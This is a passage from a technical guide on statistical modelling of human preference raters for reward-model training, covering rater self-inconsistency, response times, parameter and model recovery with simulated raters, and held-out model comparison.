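The identity for τ assumes that a rater's two judgments are independent given the rater and the pair, meaning the second is a fresh draw from that person's probabilities. Memory breaks this assumption because a rater who recalls choosing A may choose it again to be consistent, or to avoid thinking about the pair again.

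The error makes noise look like persistent disagreement between raters. Suppose that raters don't differ at all, and that two independent labels disagree 40% of the time, whether they come from two people or from one person asked twice. If raters answer a quarter of the repeats from memory, measured self-disagreement falls to 30%, and the identity gives a persistent disagreement of 0.20 when the true value is zero.

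Waiting longer reduces this problem but gives raters more time to change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored a subset of images after six months. The two rounds had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The disagreements seemed to come more from the rater's growing sensitivity to errors in how the images represented people than from ambiguity in the images. Applying the identity would treat such a change as noise and underestimate how much raters differ at any one time.

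No gap between repeats is ideal, but a team can try several. If raters disagree with themselves much less often after an hour than after three days, and about as often after three days as after ten, memory is probably affecting only the one-hour repeats.

### How stable raters' judgments are

Psychologists and survey researchers have long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes, following the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given months earlier. A rater with a constructed preference does care about relevant considerations but forms a judgment on the spot, so the result depends on which consideration comes to mind. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information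 about the rater's values.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistent ratings are in AI training data by searching two datasets for cases where one person had rated very similar items. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

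Neither figure cleanly measures how often raters contradict themselves. In an appendix to the same work, the researchers apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and find 55% inconsistent. About half of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved two different replies, which a rater might have good reason to score differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those differ in ways that the researchers thought should change the rating, such as asking for a pupil's personal details instead of just grades. By their classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the expected direction.

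The strictest evidence in PRISM is 44 cases where the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers read all 44 cases and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 errors in doing the task and one a genuine but unsettled view. But they left out exact repeats with closer scores, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. They also considered content when classifying the cases, which makes it less surprising that they judged all 18 with generic content to be non-attitudes.

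The rewording evidence is more useful for choosing a rater model. On the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two of these pairs look alike by that measure but have quite different implications:

| Equivalent pair | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average ratings of the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
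| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally erratic on both. On the app prompts their changes cancelled out, as a model with random noise predicts. On the reactor prompts they did not, and one wording raised the average by 15 points. (One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some of the 15 points could reflect a real difference.)

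### What happened when inconsistent raters were filtered out

The earlier finding that filtering flipped 18.6% of harm classifications is based on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the variance of each person's ratings within a theme with the variance across random sets of that person's ratings. Raters below the median on this measure gave harm ratings 13 points higher than those above it. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and classified each prompt as harmful or not by majority vote.

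This result is weaker than it sounds. The consistency measure doesn't use repeated items, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe requests within a theme can score as inconsistent. The appendix reports that the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels used only the more consistent raters and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Some verdicts would also flip if the panels used a random half of the raters.

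Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the content and wording. They give two reasons against absorbing the inconsistencies into a richer noise model: a non-attitude and a constructed preference need different treatment, and the errors lean towards permissive harm ratings instead of being symmetric. But the direction of the errors doesn't rule out ordinary carelessness. If careful raters average above 50, random answers will pull the average down, as a lapse rate predicts.

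They also point out that systematic inconsistencies won't average out at scale. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering improves the reward model.

Other test–retest results from 2026 vary widely. At the low end, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two chatbot answers to each of their own past questions, only one of which was written with access to personal details about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A noisy rater model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few repeats it could be chance.

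*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found repeat agreement near the high end. Eight people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and saw three pairs again in reversed order at least 12 items later. Depending on the kind of similarity, they repeated 16 to 19 of 24 ratings exactly, and every repeat was within one point of the original. Ratings by different people were within one point only 78% to 84% of the time, which suggests some disagreements between raters were persistent. However, the gap was short enough that memory may have helped, and judging similarity is probably easier than judging which answer is better.

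A team needs to measure self-disagreement and disagreement between raters on the same pairs and with the same pool of raters. Combining rates from different studies can give impossible results. The raters in OpenAI's 2022 work agreed with one another 73% of the time. Combining that with the 68% self-agreement rate above gives a persistent disagreement of 2 × (0.27 − 0.32) = −0.10, but this quantity is a variance and can't be negative.

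Average preferences can be stable even when individual preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the labels into random halves, and found a split-half reliability of about 0.97 for the overall preferences. This is good evidence that more labels of the same kind would give similar averages, but it doesn't show that the averages are free of shared bias.

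### Response times

Response times are easy to record and, in theory, can be very informative. They are usually described with the drift-diffusion model, in which a rater accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary, $+b$ for answer A or $-b$ for answer B. The evidence drifts at an average rate $v$, which is A's reward minus B's reward for that rater. The probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 2b$. The model also predicts that a larger difference in reward produces a faster choice.

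In the earlier example, 70% of raters prefer A by 2 points and 30% prefer B by 6, so A wins most of the labels despite its lower average reward. With $b$ = 0.5, the raters who strongly prefer B take less than half as long to decide, on average, as those who mildly prefer A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable weighting of choices by response time recovers the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. In the paper's tests on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between payments at different times, more data did not remove the bias in estimates from choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion about adapting a reward model to people it hasn't seen.

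The main weakness is assuming that every rater has the same boundary. A cautious rater with twice the boundary and the same 2-point preference takes about 2.5 times as long, which a team would misread as a weaker preference. Reading time is another problem, because long answers take longer to read whatever the rater thinks of them.

Evidence from real language data is so far discouraging for response times. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their ResponseRank method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labelled each comparison. Response times were not a useful sign of preference strength, even when compared only within each rater, perhaps because raters also had to fill in reasons and other details, which made the timing less precise. Using agreement among the four raters instead raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry baseline.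 Asking raters how strong their preference was added 0.6 points, which could be chance. For now, a team should probably log response times but spend its money on extra raters.

### Training raters to fit the model

A team could also change the raters to suit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a delivery game similar to the one used to compare the regret and partial return models. They taught participants the game's reward, then tried three ways of steering them towards one of the two models.

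Displaying each clip's regret or partial return next to it made people's choices fit the intended model better. This only shows what is possible, since a real team doesn't know the reward and couldn't calculate either number. Training people to calculate the number themselves also improved the fit, with 10 people in each group. But when people learned the method in one game and applied it in another, only the partial-return training shifted their choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret exhausted people, and the untrained group was already fairly close to the regret model.

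The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards the partial return model. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to favour a third model instead moved choices significantly towards the regret model.

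A closer fit usually led to a better reward. However, labels from participants trained on partial return fit that model much better than labels from untrained participants, yet the rewards learned from them were worse. The researchers attribute this to limits on what the labels could identify rather than to the training.

The larger risk is that training raters changes what the labels measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their values without changing the values. They could check this because they had assigned the reward. Raters of chatbot answers bring their own values, and nobody can check whether training has changed those. For example, if a team trained its raters to ignore length, the length effect might vanish from the labels. That would improve the reward if length had been a bias, but if readers benefit from longer answers, the raters would have learned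 to hide something they value. The plain Bradley–Terry model would fit equally well in both cases.

Training raters therefore makes good fit even weaker evidence than usual. Teams that train their raters should keep an untrained group for comparison. Changing the question raters are asked is also a useful experiment, because rival models predict different responses to the change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different questions, since each can contain information that the others lack.

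### What a diagnostic subset costs

In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 10,000 labels cost $0.50 each, so repeating 5% of them adds 500 labels and $250 to a budget of $5,000. That price is plausible for crowd work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants earned $14 an hour for a half-hour session with about 15 comparisons, or roughly $0.47 per comparison.

Repeats alone don't give the persistent disagreement, which also needs a different rater for each of the same pairs. A fuller design might take 500 pairs from the main dataset and collect four more labels for each:

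- one from the original rater several days later
- one from a different rater
- one from a third rater who can abstain
- one on a version with a reworded question or a padded answer

If the team randomises the order of the answers every time, measuring position bias needs no extra labels. In total, the team needs 2,000 labels, which cost $1,000, and time to write the variants.

If the disagreement rates were 40% and 25%, this design would estimate persistent disagreement at between about 0.2 and 0.4, and the non-binary share to within about 4 percentage points. These margins assume that the labels are independent, so the team should spread the labeling over many raters. If only five raters did all of it, the estimate would mostly describe those five people.

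The subset can't classify individual pairs or raters. With the thresholds from their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues' formula requires about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 ordinary labels to guarantee with 95% confidence that a team correctly identifies the source of disagreement on a single pair. The formula is a worst-case bound, and their simulations needed far fewer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but with 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater who is consistent 75% of the time has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify raters who constantly contradict themselves, but not to rank the others.

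The design adds 20% to the cost of 10,000 labels but only 2% to the cost of 100,000, because the number of extra labels it needs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With experts who charge $10 a label, it would cost $20,000. A team that can't afford all four additions should choose the one on which its leading models' predictions differ most. To test whether length is a value or a bias, it should choose the padded answers, since both models make the same predictions about repeats. Fifty labels on padded pairs would usually be enough to distinguish a 73% win rate from an even split.

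## Recovering known parameters and models from simulated raters

Simulated raters let a team check its fitted reward against the true one, which is unknown for real raters. The team chooses a reward and a rater model, generates labels from them, fits those labels as if they were real, and compares the fitted reward and rater model with the ones it chose. If the method fails here, where every assumption holds, there is little reason to trust its results on real labels. Simulated labels cost almost nothing, so a team should run this test on its planned design before paying for real ones.

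The standard guide is a tutorial for psychologists by Wilson and Collins (2019), *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. It describes parameter recovery, which tests whether fitting a model to simulated data returns the parameter values used in the simulation, and model recovery, which tests whether model comparison selects the model that generated the data.

### Parameter recovery

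For preference labels, the procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Copy the real annotation design, with the same pairs of answers, the same number of labels per rater, the same rule for ordering the answers and the same rule for dropping careless raters.
2. Choose the true values. An existing reward model's scores can serve as the true reward, and parameters such as β, the lapse rate and the position bias can come from a plausible range.
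3. Draw a label for every pair from the probabilities these values imply.
4. Fit the labels with the code that will later fit the real ones.
5. Repeat with new true values, and plot each recovered value against the true one.

Ideally the points lie close to the diagonal. Wilson and Collins recommend looking at the plot as well as the correlation, because a correlation can hide a bias. If every estimate is half the true value, the correlation is perfect but the estimates are wrong. Poor recovery means either that the design provides too little information or that the code has a bug, which they say is fairly likely in their experience.

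Take the earlier team that wanted to estimate the weights on accuracy and length from 1,000 labels, when its more accurate answers were almost always longer. Suppose it simulates raters whose true length weight lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The standard errors given earlier imply roughly these results:

| Simulated labels | Correlation between true and recovered length weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 with accuracy and length correlated at 0.99 | 0.48 |
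| The same, plus 100 uncorrelated | 0.87 |
| 1,000 uncorrelated | 0.97 |

For a model this simple, the Fisher matrix gives the same answer without any simulation. Simulation is more useful for a reward network, where no convenient formula exists. Retraining a large network hundreds of times takes too much compute, but a team could refit only its last layer in most runs and retrain the whole network in a few.

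The team should also plot the recovered parameters against each other. If the true values were unrelated but the recovered ones are correlated, the parameters are trading off. Lapse rate and β trade off when the two answers in every pair have similar rewards. With a reward difference of 1, a rater with β = 1 who answers at random 10% of the time picks the better answer 70.8% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.9 who never lapses picks it 71.1% of the time. At a difference of 5, the figures are 94.4% and 98.9%, so adding some pairs with large reward differences separates the two parameters. This is a reason not to follow too strictly Sun and colleagues' advice to pair answers with similar rewards.

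Recovery can also succeed for some true values and fail for others. Wilson and Collins simulated a gambler who learns from the payouts while choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines, one that pays out 20% of the time and one that pays out 80%. The model has a learning rate, which controls how quickly the gambler updates each machine's estimated value, and an inverse temperature β, which controls how consistently the gambler chooses the machine with the higher estimate. Over 1,000 simulated gamblers with different parameters, fitting recovered β best when it was between 1 and 10. Above that range, choices are nearly deterministic, so a higher β hardly changes them. The learning rate was also harder to recover when β was outside the range. When β is very low, for instance, choices are almost random and contain little information about what the gambler has learned.

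### Leaving out a bias spoils the other estimates

A modeller may not care about a rater's habit of favouring one side of the screen. Leaving it out of the model can still damage the parameters that matter. Wilson and Collins show this with a gambler who leans towards the left-hand machine:

$$P(\text{left}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}} + B]\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the gambler's current estimate of each machine's value and $B$ is the side bias. They simulated gamblers who played ten pairs of machines for 50 choices each, then fitted the choices with and without $B$. Including $B$ greatly improved the recovery of both the learning rate and β. Without $B$, the model can account for a choice of the worse machine on the left only as noise, which distorts the estimates of the other parameters.

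Position bias has the same effect on comparisons between answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied AI judges, each with its own β, which they call the judge's sensitivity. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers with probability $p$, and each answer appears first half the time, a fit that ignores position gives approximately

$$\beta_{\text{fitted}} \approx 4p(1-p)\,\beta$$

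when the answers are close in quality. A judge who picks the first answer 60% of the time loses only 4% of its β, which is why the earlier example of position bias seemed nearly harmless. At 90%, the fitted value is 36% of the true one.

Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results doesn't fix this. Suppose one answer is better by 0.2 and β is 1. A judge without position bias prefers it 55.0% of the time. A judge with the 90% bias prefers it 91.7% of the time when it comes first and 12.0% when it comes second, an average of 51.8%. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first, but the better answer's lead is still much too small. The error can be larger if the order is unbalanced. In one of Liu and colleagues' calculations, the better answer comes first only 40% of the time and the fitted β is 0.528 instead of 1.

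If every rater has the same position bias, the fitted rewards all shrink by a similar factor, and retuning the drift penalty τ largely corrects for this. Position bias does more damage when it differs between raters and the team drops or downweights those with low sensitivity β. One AI judge in Liu and colleagues' data chose the first answer in over 99% of the matched comparisons and ranked 17th of 18 in sensitivity. A low weight was probably right for that judge, since its choices hardly depended on the answers. But on three of the four datasets, accounting for position changed which judges a team would drop for low sensitivity. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, accounting for position also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to the top of the ranking, in agreement with human votes.

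Liu and colleagues also tested the formula on prompts they had not used to estimate the position effects. The predicted shrinkage closely matched the observed values for 15 judges, with a correlation of 0.99. This confirms that the formula describes the gap between the two fits, but it can't confirm that the adjusted β is right, because nobody knows a real judge's true β. They therefore used simulated judges with known parameters to test the adjustment. Modelling position improved the recovery of both sensitivities and rankings, and the 95% confidence intervals for one system beating another contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. The algebra applies equally to human raters, although their position bias may be much weaker.

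### Model recovery

For model recovery, the team simulates many datasets from every candidate rater model, fits every candidate to each dataset, and records which one wins by the criterion it will use on the real labels. The results go into a confusion matrix, with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that won. Suppose a team compares a simple rater model with a richer one:

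| Model that generated the labels | Simple model wins | Richer model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 95% | 5% |
| Richer | 60% | 40% |

The simple model wins 95% of its own datasets, which may look reassuring. But with real labels the team sees only the winner and has to work backwards to the model that produced it. If both models were equally likely to be true beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{simple true} \mid \text{simple wins}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} = 0.61,$$

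$$P(\text{richer true} \mid \text{richer wins}) = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.05} = 0.89.$$

The simple model usually wins whichever model is true, so a win for it is weak evidence. The richer model loses most of the datasets simulated from it, but when it does win, that is fairly strong evidence in its favor. Wilson and Collins use the term "inversion matrix" for the table of probabilities that each model generated the data, given which model won.

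The starting probabilities need not be equal. If the team had good reason to think the richer model was 80% likely, the simple model would have a probability of only 28% after a win. The percentages also have sampling error. With 100 simulated datasets per model, the 60% could easily be off by ten points.

Wilson and Collins ran this test on five models of the slot-machine task. The models' strategies were choosing at random, usually staying after a win and switching after a loss, learning each machine's value, repeating recent choices, and combining learning with repetition. They simulated 100 datasets from each model with randomly drawn parameters, then selected the best model for each dataset by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores fit minus a penalty for each parameter.

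The random model won every dataset it had generated. It also won about a fifth of the datasets from the other four models, so when it won, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54%. The combined model won only 30% of the datasets it had generated, but when it won, the probability that it had generated the data was 97%.

Much of the confusion between models arose because some simulated gamblers had a β near zero, which made their choices almost random whatever rule they followed. When Wilson and Collins raised every β by 1, the models became much easier to tell apart. Candidate models that are distinguishable with careful raters can therefore become indistinguishable when raters are careless.

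Model recovery also shows whether diagnostic labels are worth buying. The model that treats length as a value and the one that treats it as a bias fit every simulated dataset of ordinary comparisons equally well. Suppose the team adds 50 of the padded pairs described earlier, with padding that is merely useless to readers. Choosing the model that makes those 50 labels more probable gives the right answer in about 97% of datasets simulated from the value model and about 94% of those simulated from the bias model.

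### Does the recovered reward rank answers correctly?

Psychologists usually fit a model to learn about its parameters. A team training an AI system cares more about whether the reward ranks good answers above bad ones, so it needs a check that cognitive modellers rarely do. The team simulates raters with one model, fits a different model to the simulated data, and compares how the fitted and true rewards rank the answers.

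Some wrong rater models still rank answers correctly, which is all Sun and colleagues require of a reward. Ignoring lapses does not harm the ranking, nor does ignoring a shared position bias if each answer appears first equally often. If one answer appears first more often, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.2, β is 1, and the bias towards the first position is worth 1 in log-odds. If A appears first only 30% of the time, it wins 45% of the labels and the fitted model ranks B above A.

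The result also depends on which answers the team uses for the check. Suppose the simulated raters have the length bias from the running example, so the true reward is accuracy alone but a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives accuracy plus 0.5 times length. If accuracy and length are normally distributed across answers, it does as follows:

| Answers used for the check | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of the possible gain in accuracy from picking the top-scoring answer |
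|---|---|---|
| Like the training answers (correlation 0.99, equal spread) | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy and length unrelated, equal spread | 85% | 89% |
| Unrelated, with length varying three times as much as accuracy | 69% | 55% |

The last column compares keeping the sampled answer with the highest fitted reward against keeping the most accurate one. The wrong rater model seems harmless on answers like those in the training data. The reward is much worse when length is no longer correlated with accuracy, which policy training encourages. The check should therefore include both held-out pairs from the original dataset and answers that a policy could plausibly learn to write, such as padded ones.

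The choice of training pairs can change the ranking too. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit converges with unlimited data to the closest Bradley–Terry model in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Two teams with the same raters can therefore end up with different rankings if they show those raters different pairs. The weighting makes no difference in the long run if the raters do follow the model.

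*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, where a and b form one group and c and d form another. The preferences contain a cycle, since b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% and c beats b 64%. Averaged over pairs from different groups, the log-odds favour the first group, but the fitted reward is lower on average for that group. Most of the log-odds advantage comes from b's 98% win rate over d, which the fit can't reproduce without getting other pairs badly wrong.

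In the same example, the learned rewards depend on how often raters see each pair. If raters see all six pairs equally often, d almost ties with b for the highest reward. If they see pairs as often as the example's starting model would generate them, d falls to the bottom, roughly level with a. The example is contrived, and no single ranking is fully correct when preferences go in circles. But a team that suspects its raters deviate from the Bradley–Terry model can easily repeat the simulation with a different mix of pairs and see whether the top answers change.

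### Partial recovery in two studies from 2026

Recovery often works for one quantity in a model but not for another. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from how people played two simulated road games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a highway. Their model assumes that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number depends on the situation. It combines policies that share one reward but plan to different depths, and a router gives the probability of each depth in each situation.

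The researchers derived two measures for each person. The depth shift is how much further ahead the person seems to plan near a vehicle than in a safe situation, and it can be negative. Depth variability is how strongly the person's planning depth depends on the situation in general. To test both measures, the researchers generated artificial players from the fitted models, had them replay the same maps or traffic, refitted the router and compared the new measures with the originals.

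The refitted depth shifts put the artificial pedestrians in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On the highway, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.84 across three training runs. The correlation for depth variability among pedestrians was only 0.59.

Kim and colleagues also generated artificial players whose planning depth did not depend on the situation, so their true depth variability was zero. The median recovered value was still 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the normal artificial players. Much of what this measure picks up is therefore not dependence on the situation.

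This weakens one of the study's findings about real people, a correlation of −0.30 between depth variability and anxiety. In the artificial players, the correlation was −0.17 when planning depth depended on the situation and −0.24 when it didn't. The real correlation could therefore arise from differences in how often people use each depth overall, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding that more impulsive drivers had a larger depth shift on the highway is better supported. After controlling for game score, the correlation between impulsivity and depth shift was 0.42 in the real data, and between −0.19 and 0.11 in artificial players with no true shift.

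Even the good results test only part of the method, because the researchers kept the reward and the policies fixed and refitted only the router. When they retrained the whole highway model from a different random start, the new depth shifts barely agreed with the old ones, with rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.28. A team that shows it can recover β and the position bias with its reward network fixed has the same gap in its evidence, because it hasn't tested whether it can recover the reward it plans to train on.

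Model recovery was also uneven in Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*. They asked 96 people to learn and recall melodies, and compared five models of how people compress a melody in memory. A model with two libraries of reusable patterns fitted 53 of the 96 people best. One library was for the current melody and the other was shared across melodies. A version with only the shared library came second, fitting 21 people best.

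In simulations, when model comparison selected the two-library model, it was the true model 76% of the time, compared with only 55% for the single-library model. The researchers explain that the single-library model can behave like the other models, depending on how one parameter is set. With one setting it rarely reuses patterns and behaves like a fixed grammar, while with another it repeats whatever came up early, like the simplest repetition models. The evidence for the two-library model across the whole group is reasonably good, but the model assigned to any one person is much less certain, especially for the 21 people assigned to the single-library model. A team sorting individual raters by model will probably face the same difficulty, since it usually has far fewer labels per rater than in total.

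### Simulation-based calibration

Parameter recovery mostly tests the estimates themselves. Fitting a rater model by Bayesian methods also produces a posterior distribution, which expresses how uncertain each parameter is, and a bug can make that distribution too narrow or too wide. A single simulation can't reveal this, because even correct code will leave the true value outside its 95% interval one time in twenty, and faulty code can produce intervals so wide that they always include it.

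Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, propose a test that uses many simulations:

1. Draw true parameter values from the prior, the distribution that expresses what the team believed before seeing any labels.
2. Simulate labels from those values.
3. Fit the model and draw, say, 99 samples from the posterior.
4. For each parameter, count how many samples fall below the true value, which gives a rank from 0 to 99.

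If the computation is correct, every rank is equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks over many simulations should be flat. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide on average, and a U shape means they are too narrow. A slope means they are biased. For example, if the posterior samples are systematically too low, the true value tends to rank high.

Talts and colleagues stress that this check covers only the computation, not whether the model is true or rich enough. A flat histogram also doesn't show that the labels are informative. If a model has separate terms for the value of length and for length bias, a correct posterior remains as uncertain about the split between them as the prior allows, and the histogram is still flat. Plotting true against recovered values would reveal the problem.

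### Ways to get a misleading pass

The easiest way to pass a recovery test is to simulate an unrealistically wide range of parameters. In the first example of this section, the worst design recovered the length weight with a correlation of 0.48. If the team lets the true weight vary from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the same design gives a correlation of about 0.9. The estimates are no more precise, and the correlation rises only because the true values are more spread out.

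Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range of simulated parameters to the fitted values if the team already has data, or to published values if it doesn't. For a completely new model, they suggest simulating widely to find out where recovery fails. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* took the first approach, simulating choices between gambles with parameter values estimated from 43 real participants. *The value of confidence* took the second, simulating 250 datasets at every point on a grid of parameter values with the program that had generated the real experiment's designs. It reported both the confusion and the inversion probabilities.

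Simulating too few parameter combinations can also hide a failure. The earlier regularised fit always split the length effect evenly between value and bias. If the team simulates only raters whose true split is even, recovery looks perfect. Simulating raters whose length effect is all value or all bias would show that the even split comes from the regularisation penalty.

A more serious mistake is to simulate only raters who obey the model under test. If the simulated raters value length and follow the plain Bradley–Terry model, fitting that model will recover their reward correctly. This doesn't show what happens if real raters are biased toward length without valuing it. The team should therefore also generate labels from the rival models it hopes are false, and from at least one process that none of its candidate models describes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) includes such a test. The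 simulated users' attentiveness varied continuously, but the fitted model allowed only a few distinct levels. It couldn't reproduce the true distribution, but it still separated attentive users from casual ones.

Successful recovery doesn't show whether real raters resemble the simulated ones, because the procedure uses no human judgments. Wilson and Collins call it a best-case scenario and expect the real process behind people's choices to be much more complicated than any model. Using a language model as the rater doesn't solve this problem, since the reward behind its labels is also unknown. Failed recovery is more informative, because a design that can't recover a length bias from simulated raters who have exactly the assumed kind won't reliably measure one in people.

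After fitting the real labels, the team should check that the simulations covered the fitted parameter values. If the fitted β is 0.3 and the simulations covered only values from 1 to 3, the recovery results don't apply to these raters. The team then has to repeat both parameter and model recovery near the fitted values before it interprets the parameters or the winning model.

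## Comparing rater models on held-out judgments

Once simulations show that a comparison can distinguish the candidate models, the team fits each model to the real labels and ranks them by a score. Fit to the training labels is a poor score because extra parameters almost always improve it. Wilson and Collins give an extreme example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. A model with one parameter per choice, set to whatever the person chose, fits perfectly but cannot predict any other choice.

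Milder cases are harder to notice. As a rule of thumb, each unnecessary parameter fits noise, which raises the log-likelihood of the training labels by about half a unit and lowers that of an equally large set of new labels by about the same amount. If a team with 1,000 labels gives each of its 100 raters an unnecessary personal parameter, the log loss falls by about 0.05 on the training labels and rises by about 0.05 on new ones. The training improvement is as large as the regret model's lead over partial return in the delivery-van experiment.

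### Held-out log loss, AIC and BIC

The direct remedy is to fit each model to some of the labels and score it on the rest. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters fitted to the training labels, the held-out log loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{test}} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \hat\theta),$$

where $y_i$ is a held-out label and $x_i$ is everything the model may use to predict it, such as the prompt, the answers and their order. Unlike accuracy, log loss penalises a model for being overconfident.

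A single split keeps the test labels out of fitting, and its score depends on which labels happen to land in the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides the labels into k groups, usually five or ten, and fits the model k times, each time holding out a different group and scoring the model on it. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each label its own group. It suits small rater models that take seconds to fit, but a reward network would need retraining once per label.

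Two formulas approximate this kind of penalty from a single fit. For a model with $d$ parameters, $n$ labels and a maximum likelihood of $\hat L$,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2d - 2\log\hat L, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = d\log n - 2\log\hat L,$$

and the lower score wins. AIC (the Akaike information criterion) estimates predictive performance, and dividing it by $2n$ gives an approximate log loss on new labels. BIC approximates how probable the labels are under the model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. It suits a team that wants to know which of a few small models generated the labels, provided that one of them did.

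AIC and BIC can disagree about whether to add a parameter to a rater model. With 1,000 labels, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve AIC and by more than about 3.5 to improve BIC. A position bias of 0.1 in log-odds makes the first of two equally good answers win 52.5% of the time. Modelling that bias on 1,000 such pairs raises the log-likelihood by about 1.75 on average, which improves AIC but not BIC.

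Neither formula works for a reward network, because the number of weights is a poor guide to how much the network can overfit. Both also treat labels as independent. Cognitive modellers usually set $n$ to the number of trials, as Seriès does in *Computational modelling of Human Behavioural Data*, but if 20 raters produced 1,000 labels, the right $n$ for a parameter that varies between raters may be closer to 20. For most preference data, cross-validation is the safer choice. The team should still tune its models using only the training labels, because if it tries 20 versions and reports the best held-out score, that score will overstate how well the model predicts new labels.

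### The split decides what the score means

Cross-validation measures how well a model generalises, but the team has to choose what it should generalise to.

| Held out | What the score tests | How a bad model can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | Filling gaps in this dataset | It memorises which answer won each pair |
| Whole prompts | New questions, same raters | It learns these raters' habits |
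| Whole raters | New people, same questions | It memorises verdicts on these questions |
| Later dates | Changes in raters and answers over time | Little has changed yet |
| A new elicitation condition | Changes in how raters judge | The condition doesn't affect what the models disagree about |

Holding out single labels is the easiest option and often the worst. Suppose every pair has five labels, and 84% of raters prefer the same answer on each pair. A lookup table stores the majority label for every pair in the training data and guesses on the others. If the team holds out one label per pair, the table predicts 79% of the held-out labels correctly, even though it is right only half the time on new prompts.

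Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test labels that the model won't have in use. It can occur even if no pair of answers appears in both the training and test sets. The same answer may have been compared with several others, two prompts may be paraphrases, or one conversation may supply ten comparisons. The team should group such related items before splitting the data and keep each group in a single set.

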